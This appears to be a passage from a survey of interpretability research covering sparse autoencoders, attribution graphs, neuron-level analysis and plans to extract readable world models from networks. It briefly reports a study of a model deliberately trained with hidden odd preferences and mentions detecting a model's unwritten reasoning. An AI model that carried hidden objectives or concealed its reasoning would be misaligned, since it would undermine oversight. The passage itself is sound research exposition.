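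Guide Labs also tested whether people could control the model by strengthening a concept. At first, this had no effect for about a third of the concepts tested, so the company gave the model extra training for it. Another language model then rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and how well they read. Strengthening a concept scored 1.25 for expression and 1.06 for writing quality. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt, which the company had tested before the extra training, scored 0.91 and 1.59. Strengthening therefore produced more of the concept but worse writing, and the combined scores were almost equal.

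## Sparse autoencoders: finding and naming concepts in a trained language model

Guide Labs built a layer of named concepts into Steerling-8B before training it. Most language models have no such layer, so anyone who wants readable concepts has to look for them in the activations of the trained network. For several years, most researchers believed that neurons, the network's single units and the obvious place to look, mixed unrelated concepts, and many turned to sparse autoencoders to separate them.

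### Why one neuron seemed to stand for several things

The most famous mixed neuron was in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network. It responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so neither "cat" nor "car" was an accurate label. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Nick Cammarata's project at OpenAI used a language model to describe neurons automatically. Cammarata recalled in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the project found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

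The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. If the two activations are coordinates on a plane, each concept can be a direction from the center of a regular pentagon to one of its corners.

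Suppose concept 1 is present at full strength. Measuring the activations along the five directions gives 1 for concept 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A threshold just above 0.31 removes the false readings. But if concepts 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, their activations add up to a point exactly in the direction of concept 2. The measurement is then 0.62 for concept 2, which is absent, and only 0.19 each for concepts 1 and 3. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time. This is true of text, since few passages are about both tennis and tax law. Concepts also interfere with each other much less in a layer with thousands of neurons than in the pentagon, because the layer has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

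If concepts are directions, inspecting one neuron at a time can miss them, because a direction can combine the activity of many neurons. Researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing in advance which concepts they represent.

### From activations to a short list of features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions by rewriting the first network's activations as a combination of a few features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized language model from Anthropic. Each works in three steps:

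1. The encoder calculates an activation for every feature on a long list. It multiplies the language model's activations by weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. These results form the sparse code, in which nearly every number is zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each active feature by that feature's direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, and adds everything up to rebuild the original activations.

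In symbols, x is the list of original activations, x̂ is the rebuilt list, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction:

```
fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)
x̂  = d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ
L  = |x − x̂|² + λ · (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + fₙ|dₙ|)
```

The first part of the loss L is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction, |dᵢ|, because otherwise training could lower it without using fewer features, by making the feature activations tiny and the directions very long. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss over a large amount of text, without labels.

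In this small example with invented numbers, the language model has two activations, 1.2 and 1.6. The autoencoder has three features, already named for convenience, and the constant d₀ is zero.

| Feature | Encoder's calculation | Activation | Decoder's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44) |
| Fog | 1 × 1.2 − 1 × 1.6 = −0.4 | 0 | none |
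| Tower | −2 × 1.2 + 1 × 1.6 = −0.8 | 0 | none |

The rebuilt activations are 1.08 and 1.44, which are off by 0.12 and 0.16. The squared error is 0.0144 + 0.0256 = 0.04. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.18 and the loss is 0.22.

If the direction of "fog" is (1, 0) and that of "tower" is (0, 1), these two features could have rebuilt the model's activations perfectly, with feature activations of 1.2 and 1.6. But the penalty would have been 0.1 × (1.2 + 1.6) = 0.28. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder to use "bridge" alone, despite the small error. Researchers hope that when a description has few parts, those parts will also mean something to people.

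Templeton and colleagues took their activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. Their three feature lists had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each piece of text, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals. But about 65% of the features in the largest list were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text, which left roughly 12 million working features.

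Many of these features were very specific. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm or to errors in computer code.

The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild also matters. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations with those rebuilt by the best autoencoders of the time usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The missing part evidently contains some of what the model has learned, and no feature describes it.

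### How a feature gets its name

After training, a feature is identified only by an arbitrary number, much like the name G88 in the renamed MYCIN rules. To label it, researchers collect the passages in which the feature is most active and mark the words that activate it. A language model then writes a short description from these passages. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, GPT-4o mini labelled feature 2406 from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B "references to skepticism and arguments surrounding belief systems". This label is hard to test, because almost any passage about religion or philosophy could arguably fit it.

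Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score their labels against passages in which the feature was active. A label got 3 points if it cleanly matched the marked text, 2 if it was loosely related, 1 if it was only vaguely related to the passage, and 0 if it was irrelevant. This method finds false alarms but not misses, because Opus was never shown passages that fit the label but did not activate the feature. The researchers also chose features with straightforward meanings for this test, so the scores do not represent all the features.

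Other tests include passages in which the feature is inactive. In a detection test, a language model is given the label and predicts which passages activate the feature. The difficulty depends on the inactive passages. Suppose a feature responds only to tennis, but its label is "sport". The language model will score almost perfectly if the inactive passages are random text, since few of them are about sport, but it will do no better than guessing if they are about football and golf. A simulation test is stricter because the language model has to use the label to predict how active the feature will be at every word. Researchers then compare these predictions with the real activations.

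None of these tests shows whether the language model uses the feature. To find out, researchers have to change the feature's activation and see how the model's output changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

Concept induction takes its labels from an ontology instead of a language model. Abhilekha Dalal, Pascal Hitzler and colleagues at Kansas State University applied it to neurons in an image-recognition network, using a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia. For each neuron, their program took one set of pictures that strongly activated it and another set that did not. It searched the hierarchy for classes that described the objects in the first set but not those in the second. To check a label, they collected new pictures of that class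 from the web and tested whether the neuron responded to them.

A reasoning program can use a label from an ontology straight away because the ontology relates it to other concepts. Someone would first have to add such relations to a phrase generated by a language model. But concept induction can only find concepts that are already in the ontology, and it requires information about what each picture contains.

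### From Dallas to Austin

With names for its features, a network might also have something like rules connecting them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, came closest to finding a chain of rules. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". An expert system could do this with two rules:

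- IF the city is Dallas, THEN the state is Texas.
- IF the state is Texas AND the question is about a capital, THEN the answer is Austin.

The model might do something similar, or it might have memorised that sentences with "capital" and "Dallas" continue with "Austin".

To find out, Lindsey and colleagues first built a more readable copy of the model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, calls this copy a replacement model. The copy contains a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point, while a transcoder learns to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

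The researchers then drew an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features were active for this sentence and how much each contributed to the others and to the answer. They removed the features that made little difference, labelled the rest and grouped related ones by hand. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for capitals to activate a group that made the model output "Austin".

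A diagram of the copy is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, and the model named other state capitals. The features for outputting a capital hardly changed.
- When they suppressed the features for outputting a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.
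- When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, which they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The Sacramento result is the strongest evidence that the model used a separate Texas step. The word "Dallas" was still in the sentence, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced the capital of California. This resembles changing a fact in MYCIN's records and seeing later rules use the new value. Replacing Texas with something other than an American state required a stronger intervention, perhaps because such concepts fit the step less naturally.

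However, the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The model used this shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning, and both supported the same answer. Deleting the link from Dallas to Texas, as one might delete a faulty rule in an expert system, would leave the shortcut in place. The labels were also simplified. One of the Texas features responded mainly to text about Texan law and government, a distinction that was irrelevant here but might matter for another sentence.

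Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the sentences they tried. The published examples came from that quarter, and they stressed that even these captured only a small fraction of what happened in the model. An experienced person needed one or two hours to understand a typical graph. The graphs also don't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. The replacement model copies its attention patterns from the original, so the graph doesn't show why information came from one earlier word rather than another, even when that is the important step.

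Later researchers have found the same chain in other models and automated much of the work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a program that groups and labels the features. The program found the middle step in 97 of 100 questions about the capitals of American states and other countries. Suppressing that step made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the right answer more likely. The researchers had written every question to have a known middle step, which made the task much easier than in the Anthropic study, where the method succeeded on a quarter of the varied sentences.

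*ADAG* (2026) used a similar program to label dozens of groups of units in such a graph, for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the groups hardly affected the answer. Changing one labelled "western state capitals" left the probability of "Austin" at 96.5%, while changing one labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead, a difference that a reader could not have predicted from the labels alone.

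*MicroLens* (2026) repeats the experiment in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and finds that the effect of swapping a concept depends on where in the sentence the swap is made. It uses the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" from about the seventh layer. Replacing Texas with California at that word made the model answer "Sacramento", but the same replacement elsewhere in the sentence made it name a state and stop there. The step from state to capital therefore worked only at one position, whereas a rule in an expert system applies wherever its conditions hold.

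### Features that split and absorb one another

The features of a sparse autoencoder depend on how many the researchers choose to include, whereas a concept's entry in Cyc stays the same when other entries are added. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, an effect called feature splitting. The narrower features can be useful, but the method gives no reason to treat any one of the three sets of features as the model's own set of concepts.

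Absorption is harder to notice. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to a word's first letter and found one that was active for words beginning with S, except for some such as "short". A separate feature for "short" encoded the word's first letter instead.

The penalty in the loss encourages this. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Using a separate feature for each adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single feature that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, which adds only about 1.41. Training therefore tends to produce a combined feature for "short", and the general "begins with S" feature doesn't activate on that word.

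A judge who sees only active passages would still give full marks to a label such as "begins with S", because every word that activates the feature does begin with S. But a rule with this feature as its condition would fail on "short", and a reader couldn't tell that from the label. In a written ontology, everything true of a category applies to its members unless someone adds an exception, whereas this feature's exceptions arise in training and nobody has written them down.

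Absorption also weakens any hierarchy among the features. A sparse autoencoder produces a flat list, which doesn't record that spaniels are dogs or that dogs are mammals. A longer list divides concepts into narrower cases but still doesn't record how they are related. Researchers can measure how similar two directions are, but similarity doesn't show which concept is broader. Some features can also be broken down further. When Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

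### Days of the week on a circle

The method assumes that each concept is a direction in the model's activations, and that a larger activation along that direction means more of the concept. Some concepts don't have this form. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another.

On such a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so moving two days forward is a turn of about 103 degrees, whether from Monday to Wednesday or from Sunday to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models used this position to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

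A sparse autoencoder can cover the circle with seven features, one for each day, and every label may be correct. But the list of labels does not show that Sunday is next to Monday, which is the relation the model uses in its calculation. With more features, each might stand for a short stretch of the circle that has no everyday name. The same problem arises wherever a model represents something continuous, such as a date or a position on a map.

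### Untrained networks and simple baselines

The features may not even reflect anything the language model has learned. In one test, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random, so the models could not predict text. Yet the usual average scores, including scores for how well automatic labels fitted the features, were often similar to those for trained models.

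One possible reason is that text already has the structure that sparse autoencoders are designed to find. Every word enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random layers scramble these lists but leave them different enough that an autoencoder can still find a feature for "bridge". Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but an average score does not separate them from features that would exist without training, so a fair test needs an untrained network for comparison.

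Simple methods have also beaten sparse autoencoders at practical tasks. The one usually compared with them is the linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a version in which a researcher averages a model's activations over many texts about cats. If three neurons average 0.8, 0 and 0.35, these numbers define a direction for "cat". To test a new text, the researcher multiplies each neuron's activation by its average and adds up the results. Activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.83, which suggests the text is about cats, while 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.15.

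*Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford commentary on interpretability research, cites results from AxBench, a 2025 test by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues that compared ways of detecting hundreds of concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models. Each method's score was the chance that it would rank a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe that compared the average activations of the two kinds of text scored about 0.94, while the sparse autoencoder feature with the matching label scored about 0.70.

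Labels seem to have caused much of the gap. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the score rose above 0.9. The autoencoders often had a suitable feature, but it wasn't the one whose label suggested the concept. AxBench also tested ways to make the models write about a given concept. Asking in the prompt worked best, far better than strengthening a feature.

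In the same year, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, especially requests unlike the training examples. They decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Kenny Peng and colleagues replied to these results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Somebody building a probe for cats has to think of cats first and collect examples, so the probe naturally recognises further examples better than a sparse autoencoder does. A sparse autoencoder produces its list of concepts without anyone specifying them in advance, so Peng and colleagues thought its value lay in suggesting concepts that researchers had not considered.

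Lindsey and colleagues' work on poetry supports this. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to pick the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". A probe could also have detected "rabbit" there, but only if someone had thought to look for that word at that point. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model hadn't planned a word or the features had failed to capture it.

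The same study also shows that a feature related to a behavior may not be its main cause. Anthropic had trained one model to satisfy a list of odd preferences, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The researchers were surprised to find that features for these preferences were active in every conversation, whatever its subject. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, the preference features contributed, but most of the influence came from features for ordinary cooking, through connections that bypassed them.

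This division of labour falls short of the hope behind expert systems. To correct a known fault, an engineer needs a concept that detects every relevant case and has a predictable effect when changed. A list that is useful mainly for suggestions can help the engineer decide where to start, but someone still has to build and test the detector.

### Back to single neurons

In 2026 several groups returned to the neurons that sparse autoencoders were meant to replace. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through neurons, and the circuits needed about as few neurons as they would have needed autoencoder features. Around 100 neurons controlled a model's behaviour on a grammar task. The researchers also found the chain from city to state to capital again, without using a replacement model.

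In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata claimed more broadly that the field had misread its early evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with a more modern design but the same size and data. In the new version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

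Cammarata examined samples of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2–4%. Many neurons that seemed to mix concepts had grown from a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

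The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed. Cammarata acknowledged that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the researcher considers. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit was preliminary, and requiring one precise label for every activation would give a lower number.

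Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, measured three things in a newer Qwen model:

- **How many activations matter.** This model uses only some groups of its neurons for each piece of text. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.
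- **Whether descriptions predict activity.** A language model with a written description of a neuron could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Whether descriptions can stand in for neurons.** The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

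The 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, in which a label that is too broad can still score well. The 73% figure is more informative because it measures whether the description is precise enough for the model to keep working.

The small share of important activations may be less encouraging in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated that measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that a person trying to follow one answer would have to examine about 20 times as many as in the smallest.

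In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. They used the Jacobian lens to read these lists as words. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

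One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judging by its output, its one function is to add the name "John", although the texts that activate it make it look like another cat and car neuron. An automatic description based on those texts did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. This partly answers McCarthy's 1958 complaint. People may be able to read how a network stores a fact, but correcting it still takes many changes, where an expert system might need only one.

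In practice, the neurons had some of the same limits as sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, without any training of their own.

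Sparse autoencoders could still be useful if neurons are readable, because the two methods can apply to different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream, where the model has to fit a lot into limited space, but not in the neurons that read from and write to it. Templeton and colleagues had trained their autoencoders on the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, neurons may show what each step adds, but reading everything stored in the residual stream at a given moment still requires a way to separate its directions.

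Other researchers doubt that the neuron results change much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers behind AxBench, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's estimate doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, since a person can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

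Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team had long aimed to break models down into readable parts and describe how those parts work together. Over the previous year it had moved towards problems it could help with sooner, such as finding why a model misbehaved and detecting reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

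## Proposals to build a readable world model from a network's concepts

A reasoning program needs more than named features. The label "Texas" describes what one part of a language model responds to, but an inference engine also needs a statement that connects Texas with Austin, in a form it can apply to new questions. Some researchers therefore want to move a network's knowledge into a separate world model, which would represent how things are and what leads to what. People could read this model, and an ordinary program could reason with it. Nobody has yet extracted one from a large network, but smaller projects have completed parts of the task.

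### A rule about zebras

*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* describes a way to state rules about concepts found in a vision network and then train the network to follow them. The researchers used GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1) and chose four concepts: stripes, dots, zigzags and the horse family. For each concept, they collected 150 photographs that showed it and 150 that didn't, and trained a linear probe on the network's activations to tell the two sets apart. The probe's output, between 0 and 1, measured how strongly the concept applied to a picture.

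Logical statements about these concepts also have degrees of truth. One common formula for the truth of "if A, then B" is 1 − A + A × B. If A is 0.95 and B is 0.05, the statement's degree of truth is about 0.10. Across 3,000 photographs, the statement "if it is a striped member of the horse family, it is a zebra" scored 0.98. An if-then statement counts as true when its condition is false, so this score means little unless many of the photographs showed striped, horse-like animals.

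The researchers then showed the network a quagga, an extinct member of the horse family with brown stripes, and the network classified it as a zebra. To change this, they added the concept "black and white" and a new rule:

- IF the animal belongs to the horse family AND is striped AND is not black and white, THEN it is not a zebra.

The rule scored 0.09 at first and 0.94 after five rounds of retraining with the rule as an extra goal. The network's zebra score for the quagga was then only 0.08, although the probes still detected a striped member of the horse family with a score of 0.97.

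This comes close to editing a rule in an expert system, but the network doesn't contain the rule. Retraining adjusted the weights until the network's answers mostly fitted the rule. The same weights help to recognise other things, so someone would have to check for side effects, such as failing to recognise an ordinary zebra in orange evening light. A probe can also detect a concept that the network doesn't use, as de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found with their drawings of trains.

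### Matching one ontology to another

People chose every concept in the zebra example. A larger model could start from the many ontologies and databases people have already written, but these use different names for the same things. For example, a station is "trainstation" in the general databases NELL and "RailwayStation" in DBpedia. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used features from a language model to match such entries. They hope eventually to merge many systems into one, instead of building a new one by hand as Cyc did.

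Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads an entry along with some context from its database, such as examples of stations.
2. A sparse autoencoder turns the model's activations into features.
3. The program weights each feature by its rarity. If a feature is active for n of N entries, its weight is log(N / (1 + n)). With 1,000 entries, a feature active for 999 of them gets a weight of 0, and one active for nine gets log 100, or about 4.6.
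4. The program compares the weighted lists and picks the most similar entry in the other database.

For "trainstation", two features about railways and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity to the correct entry. When the researchers compared the model's raw activations instead, the correct entry ranked fifth and an entry for car engines ranked first.

The table shows some results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. Each figure is an average score, where a method scores 1 for ranking the right entry first, 1/2 for ranking it second, 1/3 for third and so on. YAGO and Wikidata are general databases, and Lean and Metamath are languages for formal proofs.

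| Entries to match | Wording alone | Raw activations | Unweighted features | Features weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL to DBpedia | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.976 |
| YAGO to Wikidata | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.962 |
| Chinese to English terms about conferences | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.734 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.886 |
| Lean to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.661 |

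Without the weighting, the features were usually no better than raw activations. A feature labelled "mathematical or programming notation" was active on almost any text and contributed heavily to nearly every match, and the weighting removed its influence. A search model of similar size, trained on matched pairs of texts, still did better in eight comparisons, especially in formal mathematics.

People can also inspect the program's mistakes. In one case it matched the Chinese term for "has first name" to "has name", mainly because of a feature labelled "variable names in programming code". That label poorly describes what the two terms have in common. Yang and colleagues point out that the program calculates the matches from numbers and that the labels only describe them.

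When the researchers used the method to group statements of 489 mathematical problems in four proof languages, they got 758 groups instead of 489, because many counterparts remained unlinked. Using raw activations produced 1,096 groups. A false link does more harm than a missing one, because it joins two groups that were each correct. In a merged world model, it could lead a program to apply facts about one thing to another. The main matching tests were also easier than a real merger, since the right counterpart was always among the candidates.

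The method uses a network's concepts to translate between databases. People would still have written all the facts and rules in a merged system, so it would lack anything that only the network had learned.

### From a trained network to a short program

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed taking the knowledge out of the network. They want to replace powerful neural networks with conventional programs that come with mathematical proofs of what they will and won't do. People would write the specification, with help from AI, and AI would write the program and the proof. The proof might be very hard to find, but it would be easy to check, and one existing proof checker is only 300 lines of Python.

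They don't expect the replacement to perform worse than the network, because "the black box helps for learning, not for execution." Training works well because it can improve a network's weights in many small steps, while a search through all possible Python programs has no such gradual path. Once trained, the network is just one way of carrying out a calculation.

An AI system might write down its own knowledge as code, much as a physicist can write an equation for the path of a ball. But Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this could require human-level intelligence, in which case the method would arrive too late to control the first systems that have it. A second AI system could instead examine the network's weights and activations and work out the program from them.

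In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark, tested a fixed procedure called MIPS on very small networks. They trained the networks on 62 tasks involving lists of numbers, such as adding two binary numbers. These networks read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a set of activations carried from one step to the next. For each task, MIPS looks for the smallest network that performs it perfectly, simplifies the weights without changing the answers, clusters the hidden states and searches for a short formula that connects the clusters.

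In the addition network, about 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, each 0 or 1. MIPS found that one bit was the output, which is 1 if an odd number of the two digits and the other bit are 1. The other bit becomes 1 if at least two of those three are 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts from the right:

| Place | Digits | Stored bit before | Output | Stored bit after |
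|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 100, which is binary for 4. The stored bit is the "carry" taught in school, but MIPS labelled it only *b*, and the researchers had to recognise it. They then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no amount of testing the network on examples could have established.

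MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, asked to write programs from example inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. That comparison dates from January 2024, and the best language models now write far harder programs. MIPS's 30 failures are more informative, because Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that their networks learned perfectly. In each failure, a small network contained a working algorithm that MIPS could not extract. MIPS extracted a program for addition in base 2, but not for addition in bases 3 to 7 or for finding the largest number so far.

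MIPS failed for two main reasons. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table of states, and MIPS couldn't find a formula even when a person could find one by looking at the table. Other networks used continuous quantities instead of separate states, for example to keep track of which digit was most common.

Turning a network into code, as MIPS does, doesn't automatically make it readable. For the task of summing the last five numbers, MIPS could produce a correct program full of unexplained constants such as 198, 472 and 483. When it also simplified the network's weights, it produced a program that stores five numbers and adds them up.

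Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on two assumptions, that a compact program can hold what large networks have learned and that people can specify exactly what the program should do. Both are true of addition, but perhaps neither is true of telling a shadow from a rock, which DARPA's desert cars failed to do in 2004. Researchers could test the plan by extracting programs from larger and larger networks. If the programs grew almost as fast as the number of weights, or became much less accurate, a proof about them would be of little use. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested a collection of networks trained on known algorithms, so that researchers could check whether a method recovers the right algorithm.

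### Reading a network's whole world model

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, proposed in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) that researchers aim to read and edit everything a highly capable AI system knows about the world, even if its plans and values stayed unreadable. People could then discard the rest of the system and train a new one to act on the extracted world model, or just study the model to make discoveries.

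Reading such a model one concept at a time would take too long, so the plan relies on the concepts sharing a format. Ruthenis argued that a system capable of general planning should store all its concepts in a consistent way, because it has to be able to look up any fact and can't know in advance which ones will matter. Anyone who worked out the format could then read all the concepts at once. The plan also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that people and machines will both arrive at some concepts, such as "tree", because the way the world is makes them useful.

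Ruthenis acknowledged evidence against a common format. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's answers about the tower changed to match, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower. If the model had kept its facts about Rome in one place, the edit should have changed both kinds of answers. Ruthenis suggested that researchers hadn't yet found the model's unified store of facts, or that networks develop one only when they become more capable.

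These explanations make the plan hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on the tools or on a network that is too weak. Later findings resemble the Eiffel Tower result. For example, the step from state to capital worked at only one position in the sentence. If edits still don't carry over in the most capable models, that would be strong evidence against a common format.

Even a readable model might not divide the world the way its readers need. Ruthenis noted that someone who sorts people by country will never arrive at the concept of a mathematician. A commenter added that a network might contain several concepts that roughly match a human one, and that its training would affect which ones it learned. This is a bigger problem for a concept like "human values" than for one like "chair".

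### Compressing data into symbols

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposed building a process that produces a readable world model directly. The central idea is compression. Suppose ten facts are true of all birds, and a database covers 1,000 bird species. Listing every fact for every species takes 10,000 entries. Defining "bird" once, with its ten facts, and marking each species as a bird takes 1,010. A program searching for the shortest description would therefore create the concept of a bird, although it might label the concept with an arbitrary name such as B7.

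Ruthenis would measure a description's length in a language people can read, such as Python. Copying a large neural network into Python would be a poor solution, because every weight would add to the length. If the shortest description needed unfamiliar concepts, the program would have to define them in Python. Ruthenis expects the shortest definitions to be chains of simple steps that people could follow. Understanding the result would still be like learning a huge program and a new branch of physics at the same time.

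Ruthenis argues that such a model is possible, citing the way people understand cells, economies and computer programs by dividing them into parts simple enough to hold in mind. But people can put only some of their own knowledge into words. Native speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state, and the physicians who helped build MYCIN often couldn't justify rules they used. Ruthenis replies that the knowledge people can put into words includes all of science and technology, so an equally readable model of an AI system's knowledge would still be very valuable.

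The agenda lists three unsolved problems:

- **Learning abstractions.** The program has to get from low-level data to higher-level concepts, for example from a person's cells to the person. Ruthenis considered the theory well developed.
- **Recognising the same thing in different data.** A cat can appear in any part of a picture, so no fixed group of pixels stands for it. Ruthenis had an idea of the solution but no formal statement of it.
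- **Dividing up the data.** To learn a concept, the program needs many examples of it, but to recognise the examples it already needs some concepts. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for getting around this.

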